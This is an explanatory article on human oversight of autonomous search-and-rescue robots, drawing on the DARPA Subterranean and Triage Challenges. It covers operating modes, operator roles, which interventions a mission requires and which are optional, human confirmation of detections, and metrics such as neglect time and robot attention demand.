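# Human oversight of highly autonomous robots in safety-critical missions

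## Autonomous robots and the people who oversee them

Search and rescue robots map collapsed buildings, mines, caves and other places too dangerous for rescuers, and look for survivors there. Some move only when a person drives them, while others can travel and search by themselves for long stretches. The operator of these more autonomous robots (the person who oversees them and can give them commands) mostly sets priorities, checks what the robots report, frees a robot that gets stuck and stops one that is about to do harm.

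On a typical underground mission, one operator sits at a base station, a computer near the mouth of an unmapped tunnel. Several tracked and four-legged robots go in. They are soon out of sight and, after a few bends, often out of radio contact. They split up at junctions and add what they see to a shared map. When a camera picks up a shape that could be a person, the image and its position on the map go to the operator, who judges whether it shows a survivor or a heap of clothing. Between checks, the operator may send a robot down a promising side passage or take the controls of one that is stuck against a rock.

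### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

Eight teams ran missions much like this one in September 2021, at the final of the Subterranean Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, organised the competition, and much of the evidence on overseeing autonomous robots comes from its participants. DARPA (2021) wanted to equip soldiers and first responders to explore underground spaces where sending people would be deadly. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), the contest ran for three years and cost $82 million. Preliminary rounds took place in tunnels in 2019 and in underground urban structures in 2020, and DARPA cancelled a third round in caves because of the pandemic. The final combined all three settings in one course inside the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky.

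Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 hidden objects, called artifacts, including backpacks, mobile phones, gas-filled rooms and mannequins representing survivors. A team earned a point when it correctly identified an object's type and reported its location to within five metres, but it could submit only a limited number of reports. Four team members could prepare the robots beforehand, but only one person, the "Human Supervisor", could interact with them once they were deployed. This rule pushed teams toward robots that need little attention.

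Two teams tied at 23 points. CERBERUS, an international university-led group with walking and flying robots, won because it scored its last point earlier in its run than CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. The two best teams had found a little over half of the items in the world's hardest test of this kind at the time. Members of the Australian team later ran 16 missions to compare robots with and without an operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports that comparison and describes how the team's robots and control station worked.

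### What the robots do and what the operator sees

A robot underground has no GPS signal, so it has to work out where it is while it builds its map. The Australian robots did this with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Software matches each new scan against the existing map to estimate how far the robot has moved, then adds the scan to the map. A "frontier" is any place where mapped space borders unknown space, and the robot picks the frontier that is likely to yield the most new information. One planner looks for a route to it, while a second, local planner steers around rocks and drops. The plan has to suit the machine, since a robot on legs can cross ground that stops one on wheels.

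A machine-learning detector searches the camera images for people and objects, and other sensors pick up gas or the radio signal of a phone. As Robinson and colleagues explain, the team had to accept many false alarms in order to catch the real objects, because the detectors could not be trained on a place nobody had seen. Passing on every alarm would have overwhelmed the one operator who had to check them. For the final, the team added software on the robots that recognised repeated sightings of the same object, which cut the number of candidates sent to the base station.

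The robots also divided the work among themselves. They exchanged maps whenever they were in radio range, so one robot could explore a side passage that another had left unfinished. Each robot calculated a bid for every new task, and the task went to the best-placed robot with the right equipment. Without being commanded, robots travelled back toward the base to deliver their data and returned to it when their batteries ran low.

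At the base station, the operator saw the growing map and a list of detections, each with an image and a position. Before sending a report to the judges, the operator checked that the image and position agreed. A backpack that appeared to lie inside solid rock, for example, would need a second look. Schneider and Wildermuth (2016) noted in a review of the field, *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, that operators of rescue robots usually also have live video, a joystick, and readings of temperature, radiation or battery charge. These displays support situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what is happening to the robots and what is likely to happen next. Underground, that understanding is always somewhat out of date, because a robot beyond radio range can send its data only after it reconnects.

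### Modes of operation

The Australian team gave its operator four ways of running a robot. They differ in how much of the work stays with the person.

| Mode | What the operator does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Drives the robot's movements from a distance | Carries out each movement and sends back images and readings |
| Waypoint | Marks a point on the map | Finds its own way to that point |
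| Directed autonomy | Sets tasks or priority areas | Plans, moves and shares out work with the other robots |
| Full autonomy | Assigns the mission at the start | Completes it without further human input |

Teleoperation is tiring because the operator has to watch the video, interpret it and steer all at once. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation platform for research on operators, with an example in which one person has a drone and a ground robot available. The operator spots a survivor through the ground robot's camera, records the coordinates and drives closer, switching on heat sensors to check for other casualties. When debris appears, the operator backs away with the joystick. To save time, the operator decides against calling in the drone, studies the debris's size and stability on camera, and steers slowly around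 it. The example demonstrates the platform and does not measure how operators usually behave, but it shows that driving a robot takes a series of judgements as well as hand movements.

With a waypoint, the operator chooses the destination and the robot steers itself there. Directed autonomy leaves more to the robot. The operator can assign a task such as "go to" a place or "drop communications node", which makes a robot leave behind a small radio relay, or can mark an area as important. One version of this last command gives priority to every path that runs through the marked area, so an operator can send robots into a passage by marking its mouth, even when nobody knows how far the passage goes. Robinson and colleagues report that directed autonomy was the team's most effective mode in the competition.

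The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines full autonomy as completing an assigned mission, within a defined scope and without human intervention, while adapting to changing conditions. A person still assigns the mission and sets its limits. The glossary calls every mode between full autonomy and teleoperation "semi-autonomous", and uses "remote control" only for a robot that the operator steers while watching it directly.

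A mode describes how a person is running the robot at a given moment, but it is weak evidence of what the robot could do alone. The same robot may explore by itself for 20 minutes, go to a waypoint and then need someone to drive it through a narrow gap. At the Subterranean Challenge final, the team Coordinated Robotics let its robots explore open areas by themselves, but in narrow areas the robots followed the wall or the supervisor drove them.

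### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when a robot waits for their decision before it acts, and "on the loop" when the robot proceeds unless they object. Schneider and Wildermuth describe a search robot that halts when it finds something and alerts its operator. If it then stays put until it gets an answer, the operator is in the loop. If a robot picks the next branch of a tunnel while the operator watches and can redirect it, the operator is on the loop. The operator's strongest way to object is the emergency stop, a command that halts the robot at once and overrides all its other instructions.

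The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe single decisions better than whole robots. The Australian robots kept exploring while their detections waited in the operator's list. The operator was in the loop for every report to the judges and on the loop for most route choices, with the same robots and within the same hour.

When radio contact is lost, a robot that must wait for approval stands idle until the link returns, which may delay help to a survivor. A robot that needs no approval carries on, and the operator's objections cannot reach it. The operator's silence could then mean consent, or that the operator never saw the plan. Schneider and Wildermuth listed a continuous link between robot and operator as a requirement at every degree of autonomy, but the designers of the Subterranean Challenge assumed that robots underground would lose contact and had to keep working anyway.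 In such places a person on the loop can object only some of the time, so the limits on what a robot may do alone must be set before it goes in.

### Who the people are

More than one kind of person deals with a robot during a mission. NIST distinguishes five roles:

- The supervisor follows the progress of one or more robots, gives them directions at the level of the mission, and can assign an operator to help a robot in difficulty. A commander is an example.
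- The teammate does part of the mission alongside the robot and may give it tasks.
- The operator drives the robot or provides the input that it needs at certain points. When the robot has trouble with its surroundings, such as an obstacle it cannot pass, the operator works out the problem, tries to solve it and hands control back to the supervisor.
- The mechanic, or developer, deals with faults in the hardware or software.
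- The bystander shares the robot's surroundings without being part of the mission, and may be friendly, neutral or hostile. NIST's examples are pedestrians and traffic police around a driverless car, and an injured person who stumbles toward a rescue robot would be in much the same position.

One person can hold several of these roles, or several people can share one. In the Subterranean Challenge, the single supervisor also had to act as operator whenever a robot needed help, and nobody could go in to repair a robot that broke down. Research on rescue robots mostly uses "operator" for a person who does both jobs. The distinction is still useful because the two jobs compete for that person's attention. While they are freeing one robot, nobody is supervising the others.

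### Why autonomy depends on the mission and the place

A robot that rarely needs a person is not necessarily highly autonomous. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) gives the example of a washing machine, which needs no human interaction during a wash cycle. This alone does not make it highly autonomous, because its task is fixed and conditions inside the drum vary little.

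NIST describes a robot's autonomy in three parts. Mission complexity includes time limits, required precision, risk and the amount of cooperation involved. Environmental complexity includes terrain, light, radio interference, the lack of positioning aids, and changing surroundings. Human independence is what people usually mean by autonomy, and it increases as the robot does more of its own sensing, planning and deciding. Scales that grade a robot by the share of time a person spends on it measure only human independence.

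In rescue work, counts of how often people stepped in to help a robot are comparable only when the missions and sites were similar. A robot that patrols an office corridor all night without help may be less capable than one that needs help five times in an hour of exploring a cave. NIST also proposes that risk rises with the gap between what a mission demands and what the robot can do, so a robot with a clean record in one setting may be dangerous in another. The proposal is reasonable, but NIST offered it as a working assumption and did not test it. NIST also left open how to measure the abilities behind human independence, and warned that a single combined score would probably oversimplify.

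### Rescue robots in 2026

Robots have become useful for finding casualties and judging their condition, at least in staged disasters. DARPA's more recent competition, the Triage Challenge, focuses on sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Its final simulated the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped over in cars, and others wandered about asking for help. According to Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, the winner was RoboScout, a University of Maryland team that used custom-built drones and three Spots, the four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics. The team had also done well in the first phase in 2024, according to University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*.

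The teams present their robots as support for medics. In eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*, Elenberg, speaking for a rival Carnegie Mellon University team, says medics need this support because there are too few responders in mass-casualty incidents. Drones and ground robots can show where people are, who is most at risk and how responders can reach them fastest.

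Some of the equipment public agencies are testing is much closer to teleoperation. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security described a field assessment in El Paso, Texas, in which first responders tried out a Spot-based robot with cameras, an arm and room for environmental sensors. Responders move it remotely into a hazardous area and look around from a safe distance, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026). The department presented the trial as a step toward more autonomous systems.

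Physical rescue is further off. In May 2026, DARPA was still looking for developers of robots that could link up to drag wounded soldiers to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*).

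## Decisions that need a person and help that is optional

In one hour at the base station, an operator may confirm that a photo shows a survivor, send a robot down a promising passage, order it to drop a radio relay, and drive another robot off a rock. If the operator left for ten minutes, the robots could manage without some of this help, but other parts of the mission would stop. The first step in separating necessary help from optional help is to identify the reasons for giving a decision to a person.

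### The case for keeping a person in critical decisions

Operators still drove most rescue robots by hand years after robots searched the World Trade Center in 2001 and the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) gave three reasons. Disaster sites are disordered and keep changing. The work requires human abilities, such as talking to victims or judging from incomplete information whether someone is alive. And industries where mistakes have grave consequences tend not to trust autonomous systems. Two further arguments are that some errors are permanent and that only a person has the authority to make some decisions.

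A robot in a collapsed building has little information beyond maps and images of the places it has reached. A person can add information that no sensor picks up, such as a neighbour's remark that a family was sleeping in the basement. But the operator often has a poorer view of the robot's immediate surroundings than the robot's software has. The supervisor for MARBLE, the University of Colorado team that came third in the Subterranean Challenge final, watched compressed, low-resolution video while the detector on each robot worked from the full images (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*). Even so, the supervisor used that video to steer a robot through dense fog that its planner could not handle. Incomplete information is a good reason to consult a person about the wider situation, and sometimes about an obstacle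 that the software cannot interpret, but it is a weak reason to have someone approve every step.

Permanent errors, such as knocking debris onto a survivor, are a good reason for caution, but caution does not always require a person. Because one navigation failure could end a mission, Tranzatto and colleagues designed a route planner for walking robots that gave risk five times the weight of travel time. People also make permanent errors. In the first two rounds of the Subterranean Challenge, the same team found that its operator caused a significant share of the mistakes, and blamed the pressure of competition, too little practice in unknown places and the need to work several computers at once. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. One of their own operators recalled a cave run in which people took over because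 they doubted the robots, then rolled them over and damaged them.

Waiting for a person can also be an irreversible mistake. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests in DARPA's Triage Challenge in which a correct report of severe bleeding or breathing trouble earned four points inside a "golden time window", the period in which treatment is likely to prevent death, and two points outside it. An operator's check that delayed a correct report past this window would halve its score. A check before an irreversible action is worth having when the person checking has enough information, is alert, and can answer before the delay does more harm than the mistake would.

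Chiou and colleagues gave deciding whether a victim is alive as an example of a judgement that needs a human, but robots have since taken over part of it. In one set of field tests, robots assessed 20 casualties, a mix of volunteers and lifelike manikins, amid fog and dust. They estimated vital signs and looked for visible injuries using only remote sensors. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes an earlier set of trials in which robots had up to 30 minutes to find, assess and report each casualty without human intervention.

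These systems produce estimates, and their designers mostly leave the next step to people. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set out a long-term vision in which software picks out casualties for urgent hands-on evaluation by medical personnel. *ATRACT* (2026), a design for battlefield triage with drones and wearable sensors, likewise puts the final decision under human oversight. There is a sensible reason for this even if people are no better at reading vital signs. A medic loses a few minutes if a robot wrongly ranks a dead person as urgent, but nobody may come if it ranks a living person as dead. A rescue service could therefore let robots raise a casualty's priority on their own, but require a person to confirm before anyone is removed from the list.

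Some decisions, such as calling off a search or sending a crew into a building that may collapse, need a person because someone has to answer for them. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in health care, recommends describing autonomy in four parts: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the software can recommend; how much of the work can run without constant human attention; and which people choose the goals, approve risky steps, can overrule the system and answer for the outcome. Better technology improves the first three, but accountability depends on law and on the organisation's own rules.

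A person can exercise authority over robots in advance rather than at the moment of action. For example, a commander can approve a search area and a list of permitted actions before the robots lose radio contact. That may be a more meaningful decision than an approval from an operator who has three seconds to decide and ten other windows open.

Low trust helps explain why institutions leave robots' autonomous abilities unused, but it is a weaker justification for doing so. At Fukushima, operators used pure teleoperation even though the robots had some autonomous abilities. Chiou and colleagues describe the operators as plant workers with brief training who drove the robots for many hours in protective suits, sometimes while their radiation alarms were sounding. Distrust of the software replaced the risk of software error with the risk of error by exhausted people. Some distrust is reasonable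 when a robot has no record in similar conditions, but trials can supply that record.

Better autonomy can weaken the arguments for human oversight based on missing information, permanent errors and distrust, and it is already changing the argument based on human judgement. It does not affect the argument based on authority unless an institution changes its rules.

### Planned or unplanned, necessary or optional

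NIST's glossary classifies human involvement mainly by whether it was expected. An intervention is an "unanticipated action or input by a human required to complete a task", in behaviour that is normally fully autonomous. "Interaction" can mean the activity of working with a robot, the physical means of doing so, or the "planned and anticipated" exchanges that designers provide for. By these definitions, checking a photo from a list of detections is planned interaction, and dragging a robot out of a ditch by remote control is an intervention.

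The definition of intervention covers only actions that are both unanticipated and required. In practice, an action often meets only one of these conditions. For example, an operator might act on a hunch and send a robot into a side room that it would have searched later anyway. This is unplanned and changes what the robot is doing, but the task does not require it. The check on a photo, by contrast, is expected, but the mission may depend on it.

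It is clearer to classify human interactions with an otherwise autonomous robot by two separate questions. The first is whether the interaction is an intervention, which means any unplanned action that changes the robot's behaviour. The second is whether the interaction is necessary to the mission. It is mission-necessary if the mission would fail without it, or could not lawfully or safely go ahead. It is optional support if the mission would only be slower or less thorough without it. Either kind of interaction can be an intervention or not, which gives four cases.

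| | Mission-necessary interaction | Optional support |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A person confirms a detection before a rescue crew enters a dangerous building | At a scheduled check, the operator marks the areas that robots should search first |
| **Unplanned** | The only robot that can reach a survivor jams in a gap, and the operator drives it out | The operator notices an open door and sends a robot there earlier than it would have gone |

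The names "mission-necessary interaction" and "optional support" are descriptive, and NIST's glossary has no entry for either. The closest published wording comes from Robinson and colleagues, who saw signs of a shift from "operator as necessary" to "operator as optional" in interviews with their operators. But they were describing the operator's role as a whole, and whether the same operator is necessary can change from one minute to the next.

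Biggie and colleagues use "necessary" more loosely when they write that the human supervisor is "still necessary to maximize system performance". Help that improves an already good score is valuable but optional, because the robots would have completed the run without it. Someone who overlooks this difference could mistake a team's use of a supervisor to score higher for proof that its robots cannot work alone.

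One practical difficulty with the second question is that the mission needs a definition of failure. "Find as many survivors as possible" doesn't define failure, so no single action is strictly necessary to the mission, even though every missed survivor is a serious loss. "Search every room on two floors by noon" fails if any room is still unsearched at noon, so it is possible to identify the actions that would prevent failure. A rescue service that wants to know when it needs an operator has to decide first what result it would accept.

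The other difficulty is that once an operator intervenes, nobody sees what the robot would have done if left alone, so operators have to guess and can be wrong. One operator interviewed by Robinson and colleagues watched robots choose paths that seemed to leave too little time to cover the course, but the robots covered it quickly. If the operator had been free to redirect them, the intervention would have seemed necessary, but it would not have shown whether the robots needed help.

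### How the same act changes class

The Australian team's robots could decide among themselves which one should drop a radio relay, but the operator had to give the order, because choosing where to drop it involved too many considerations to automate. For its later trials, the team placed the relays beforehand so that the operator didn't have to make this decision during the mission. MARBLE's wheeled robots carried six relays each, and during the final the supervisor ordered one robot to drop two.

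Relays let a robot report a find without walking back toward the base. A robot that can carry its data home does not strictly need one, so placing a relay is often optional. But if a robot finds a survivor 20 minutes' walk from the last point of contact with ten minutes of the mission left, only a relay already in place will get the report out in time. If the purpose of the mission is for a medic to talk to someone under the rubble, a live link is necessary however much time remains.

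Suppose a robot will reach an unsearched room in nine minutes by its own route, or in seven if the operator sets a waypoint. The waypoint is a convenience if the mission has half an hour left, but with eight minutes left it determines whether anyone searches the room. The robot might also have to leave another passage unfinished to get there.

Whether help is optional depends as much on what the robot can do alone as on the time available. In one of the Australian trials, an operator conceded that a few directions would have saved time, but the robots got to the same places before the run ended. In another, a robot squeezed through a narrow gap and then failed to generate a new task on the other side. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough to keep it going. In both runs, the operator would have helped by clicking on the map, but in the second the robot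 could not reach the same result on its own.

Some robots can free themselves when they get stuck. On the walking robots of CERBERUS, a program checked for movement and made a robot retrace its path if it stayed in one place for too long. If the planner treated the robot's own position as impossible, perhaps because of an error in the terrain map, the software cleared the map and repeated the failed command. With routines like these, a robot can do without some of the human help it would otherwise need.

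A robot can also need help that the mission does not depend on. If three other robots are still searching and can take over its unfinished passages, the operator may use their time better by leaving it where it is. In other cases, the operator cannot give the help a robot needs. One of MARBLE's four-legged robots slipped on a slick rock about 40 minutes into the final. The fall ended its run, and more attention from the supervisor would not have righted it. The team proposed a routine for the robot to right itself and restart its position estimate.

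**An emergency stop.** A person presses the stop button only in response to an unplanned event, but a safe mission may require someone to be ready to press it throughout. That person can be mission-necessary even if they never press it. In the Australian trials, a safety observer followed each robot, even on runs without operator control, and could stop it if it was about to injure a person or damage itself, a building or an object.

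Stops also differ in purpose. Stopping a robot that is about to crush someone's hand is necessary for the mission to continue safely. In one trial, an observer stopped a robot that was trying to climb a steep ramp, to protect the expensive equipment from a fall. The other robots could have carried on even if that robot had fallen.

A stop can also create new work for the operator. Under NIST's definition, an emergency stop cuts power to all moving functions at once, and the robot cannot operate again until the operator resets it. Even an optional stop therefore requires a reset if the mission still depends on that robot. The definition allows drones an emergency stop only on the ground, because a drone that loses all power in the air will fall. In flight they need a separate emergency procedure.

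### Confirming what the detectors find

Confirming a detection is the clearest example of planned interaction that a mission can require. At the Subterranean Challenge final, each team could submit only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, compared with 40 reports for 20 objects in earlier rounds. The limit discouraged guessing. The Australian team's detectors raised so many false alarms that its operator reviewed every detection before submitting it.

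Suppose the robots send 200 detections during the hour-long mission. Thirty are correct, each for a different object, and the other 170 are false alarms spread evenly through the hour. A person who checks them all approves 27 of the correct ones and mistakenly approves ten false ones. Without a review, a simpler automatic method sends the 45 detections with the highest confidence scores, and 20 of those are correct.

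| Illustrative method | Reports sent | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send each detection as it arrives, up to the limit | 45 | about 7 | about 38 |
| Send the 45 with the highest confidence | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Have a person review all 200 | 37 | 27 | 10 |

Under these assumptions, unfiltered reporting uses up the allowance on the first 45 detections and earns about a quarter of the points that human review does. With no limit, sending everything would score all 30 correct finds, three more than the person approved. Human review is valuable here because false reports use up a limited allowance.

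A real disaster has no 45-report limit, but false reports still use up scarce crew time. If each one sent a crew to dig in the wrong place for half an hour, the 170 false alarms would take 85 crew-hours, compared with five for the ten that the reviewer missed.

A person who spent 20 seconds on each detection would need 67 minutes to check all 200, which is longer than the 60-minute mission. If software on the robots first cut the list to 80, the check would take about 27 minutes. The real teams divided the work in roughly this way. MARBLE's software forwarded an object for review only if it had detected the object consistently in several images and the object was far enough from earlier finds. CERBERUS held back each visual detection until its estimated probability passed a threshold. The supervisor could then accept the detection, reject it or correct the object type, and submitted accepted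 detections to the judges in a separate step.

MARBLE's results show where human review helps. The team submitted 34 reports in the final and scored 18 points. Of the 16 failed reports, 11 gave a position that was off by more than five metres, and five were for an object when none of that type was nearby. Fourteen of the 16 were for phones, gas, or cubes that gave off a Bluetooth signal. Robots detect these largely through radio or gas readings, so a photo may be of little use in checking them. The other two were for ordinary visible objects, a backpack and a fire extinguisher. The team also had reports to spare, so it lost little by trying repeatedly to locate a phone.

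A confirmation step cannot recover an object that the detector never flagged. MARBLE's supervisor found such objects by actively searching the robots' video, which went beyond the planned check. Five of the team's 18 points came from objects that the software had missed, four seen live and one in stored images near the end of the run. This searching was unreliable, however. The robots passed near six more objects that nobody reported, and Biggie and colleagues attribute some of those misses to the supervisor's excessive workload.

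Robots can report detections without a person confirming them, as they did in the contest's Virtual Track, where teams entered software for simulated robots and the rules allowed no operator. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes the automatic arbiter that one team used in place of an operator. It collected detections from all the robots, filtered them by position and type, and ranked the rest. It also took into account which earlier reports had been valid, and capped the number of reports at each stage of the mission.

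So a team could compete without human confirmation, but it is much less certain that a rescue service could work without it. The arbiter could use the results of its earlier reports, whereas a crew may dig for hours before learning that a report was wrong. Confirmation is mission-necessary when the detectors are too unreliable given the consequences of a false report, and that can change as detectors improve. A service may also require confirmation because it wants a person to have authority over the decision, in which case better detectors would make the check easier but wouldn't remove the requirement.

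When Robinson and colleagues compared robots with and without operator control, the operator reviewed and submitted every report even in the "full autonomy" runs. The researchers considered this human confirmation "essential" because of the false alarms. To keep the comparison fair, the operator could not correct a wrong label or position, even when the image made the error obvious, and an independent person reviewed the recordings to check that both kinds of run were treated the same.

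"Full autonomy" in that experiment referred to how the robots moved and explored. The search still needed a person for a planned check. The label is compatible with NIST's definitions because a planned check is not an intervention.

### Two views of what autonomy does to interaction

Work on levels of autonomy contains two ideas about how human interaction with robots changes as robots improve. One is that it decreases. NIST treats a robot's independence from people as the inverse of its interaction with them. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026), an interview study about robots in the workplace, notes that people can interact with a more autonomous robot less often and leave it alone for longer. A teleoperated robot needs someone throughout its task, while a delivery robot can take orders at regular intervals and work unattended in between.

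The other idea is that interaction moves to a higher level. In the 2019 tunnel round of the Subterranean Challenge, the CERBERUS supervisor told each robot where to go and how to get there. By the final, the supervisor mostly coordinated the robots as a group and left the movements to them. NIST's glossary has terms for the stages of such a change. A "human-operated" robot needs someone to drive it, and a "human-assisted" one needs help with details during a task. People give a "human-delegated" robot whole tasks, and they interact with a "human-supervised" one mainly at the level of the mission.

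The workplace study contains a stronger version of this second idea, that some kinds of interaction are possible only with considerable autonomy. A robot that holds a conversation and responds to emotional cues has to perceive and react to the people around it by itself.

The two views are mostly compatible, because one is about how often people interact with a robot and the other is about what they do when they interact. An order to search a whole floor can replace a hundred steering corrections, so the operator interacts less often but each interaction matters more.

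The views do conflict over how much total work is left for the operator. On the first view, it should shrink as autonomy grows. But a robot that explores more ground also finds more things for someone to check. Suppose an operator gives a robot 40 steering commands and reviews 20 detections in an hour. A better robot might cover twice the ground with five commands and send 40 detections. The total would fall from 60 interactions to 45, but the number that need careful judgement would double. Similarly, the supervisor at MARBLE's base station spent the time between interventions watching video, reviewing detections and submitting reports.

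Interaction can also be the purpose of sending the robot in. Schneider and Wildermuth want rescue robots to carry sound and video between operators and trapped people, so that a responder can make a basic diagnosis. If a robot found its own way to a survivor, who then talked with a medic for half an hour, a scale that counts all interaction as dependence would score it lower than a robot that found nobody.

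The first view therefore works well for the help a robot needs to keep moving, and the second for the decisions and conversations that its progress makes possible. The total time people spend on a robot is a poor measure of its autonomy unless time spent on that help is counted separately from time spent on those decisions and conversations.

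## Measuring how much a robot needs its operator

The simplest way to measure how much a robot depends on people is to record how long they spend interacting with it. The intervention ratio is this time as a share of mission time, so an operator who attends to the robot for six minutes of a one-hour mission produces a ratio of 10%. Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues suggest a similar measure in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, the ratio of operator time to robot time. In their example, an operator spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then navigates by itself for an hour, which gives a ratio of 1 to 12. Those five minutes are 8.3% of the hour of driving but 7.7% of the 65 minutes of planning and driving combined, so a reported ratio needs a note of whether the total includes planning time.

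To measure how often the operator has to break off from other work, which a share of time doesn't show, Steinfeld and colleagues count interventions per unit of time. They use "intervention" only for unplanned interactions. The mean time between interventions, which is the operating time divided by the number of interventions, gives the same information. Four interventions in an hour, for example, average one every 15 minutes, although all four may have come within two minutes at one difficult doorway.

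A count of interventions weights a single click the same as a ten-minute effort to free a robot. It also depends on where the assessor draws the line between one intervention and the next. If an operator guides a robot around a rock with three waypoints in a minute, an assessor could count one intervention or three. Interaction time, the length of each episode of attention, partly makes up for these weaknesses because it distinguishes a click from a ten-minute effort.

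The table below applies the common measures to two imaginary robots. Robot A needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, and Robot B needs three minutes every half hour. Each period of attention is an intervention, and the operator always returns just before the robot's performance becomes unacceptable.

| Measure | Calculation | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention ratio | Interaction time ÷ mission time | 10% | 10% |
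| Interventions per hour | Number of interventions ÷ hours | 12 | 2 |
| Mean time between interventions | Operating time ÷ number of interventions | 5 min | 30 min |
| Interaction time | Average length of an episode | 30 s | 3 min |
| Neglect time | Time alone before performance becomes unacceptable | 4.5 min | 27 min |
| Robot attention demand | Interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time) | 10% | 10% |
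| Free time | 1 − robot attention demand | 90% | 90% |

Both robots take six minutes of the operator's time per hour, but they suit different missions. Robot B can work beyond radio range for 25 minutes, while Robot A would stop being useful in less than five. Robot B also gives the operator 27 uninterrupted minutes to check photos. But Robot A never occupies the operator for more than 30 seconds at a time, which helps if something urgent may happen elsewhere.

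Frequent interruptions also take up some of the operator's time that the 10% may leave out. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds each time to work out where a robot is and what it was doing, and the log starts only at the first command. Robot A then takes up ten minutes of every hour (17%), and Robot B takes up six minutes and 40 seconds (11%).

### Neglect time and attention demand

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* presents a set of measures for comparing robots and their controls, including neglect time, robot attention demand and free time. It begins with a curve that shows how a robot's effectiveness declines the longer a person leaves it unattended, a property Olsen and Goodrich call "neglect tolerance". An assessor chooses the lowest acceptable effectiveness, and the neglect time is how long the unattended robot takes to fall below it.

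Robot attention demand (RAD) is the share of a task's total time for which one robot needs its user's attention. The original formula uses interaction effort (IE) and neglect tolerance (NT), measured as a time:

RAD = IE ÷ (IE + NT)

Free time (FT) is 1 − RAD. Dividing 1 by RAD gives a first estimate of fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. When someone drives a robot by hand, NT is close to zero and RAD approaches 1.

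Olsen and Goodrich chose to measure effort instead of time because nobody can see exactly when a person is interacting with a robot, since most of the work is mental. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan a solution and translate that plan into commands. Logs reliably record only the last step.

They therefore estimate effort indirectly. Rearranging the formulas gives IE = NT × (1 − FT) ÷ FT. For Robot A, with a neglect time of 270 seconds and 90% free time, effort is 30 seconds. But free time is also hard to observe, so experimenters give people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and use their performance on it as a stand-in for free time. The resulting effort score has no meaningful units, but it can still show that one control screen demands less effort than another. The formula in the table, which uses interaction time instead of effort,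 is easier to apply, but its accuracy depends on how well the experimenters recorded when the operator was paying attention.

RAD measures how much attention a robot needs, while the intervention ratio measures how much it received. The two can differ, even though they look like the same number in the table, because an anxious operator may give a robot twice the attention it needs and an overloaded one may give it half.

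Trust can also affect neglect time, depending on how researchers measure it. One method is to put a robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it makes acceptable progress alone. This measures the robot and the difficulty of the task. The other method is to watch a real user and time how long after one instruction the user gives another or performance drops. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, for example when it was heading quickly toward its target but into a dead end. Users who distrusted a robot stepped in sooner, which shortened its neglect time.

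A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Slowing down a robot that stops at every obstacle lets the operator leave it alone for longer, but the robot also takes longer to get anywhere. A robot given instructions in formal logic might work unattended for hours, but writing them could take so long that its RAD goes up. Developers can also move the effort outside the mission by reprogramming the robot between runs. Olsen and Goodrich count this work as interaction, and a rescue service that has to call in the developers before each deployment would have good reason to do the same.

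### How experimenters measure neglect time

People don't usually ignore a robot for exactly 20 seconds, so an experiment has to control how long they ignore it. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, asked 40 people to guide simulated robots to goals in mazes. The participants completed 120 ten-minute sessions with three kinds of control. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next intersection, and some placed markers on a map for it to follow.

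Each session repeated the same cycle:

1. The participant attended to a robot for as long as they wanted, then pressed a button to leave it.
2. The software kept them away from that robot for a set period. This lasted between 5 and 30 seconds for robots with intersection commands, and between 10 and 60 seconds for robots with map markers.
3. Meanwhile, the participant looked after a second robot. If both robots were unavailable, they did two-digit sums.
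4. When the period ended and the participant was free, the software returned the first robot to them and recorded how its performance recovered.

Joystick users had little reason to leave a robot, because it stopped doing useful work as soon as they left. The software therefore cut them off after ten seconds.

Throughout the session, the software measured the robot's performance as its speed toward the goal divided by the highest possible speed toward it. A score of 1 meant the robot was approaching as fast as it could, and a negative score meant it was moving away. Crandall and Goodrich averaged many cycles to get one curve showing how performance declined during neglect and another showing how it recovered during attention. They set the minimum acceptable performance at 50% of its expected peak and used the curves to find how long a robot could be left alone and how long each episode of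 attention should last.

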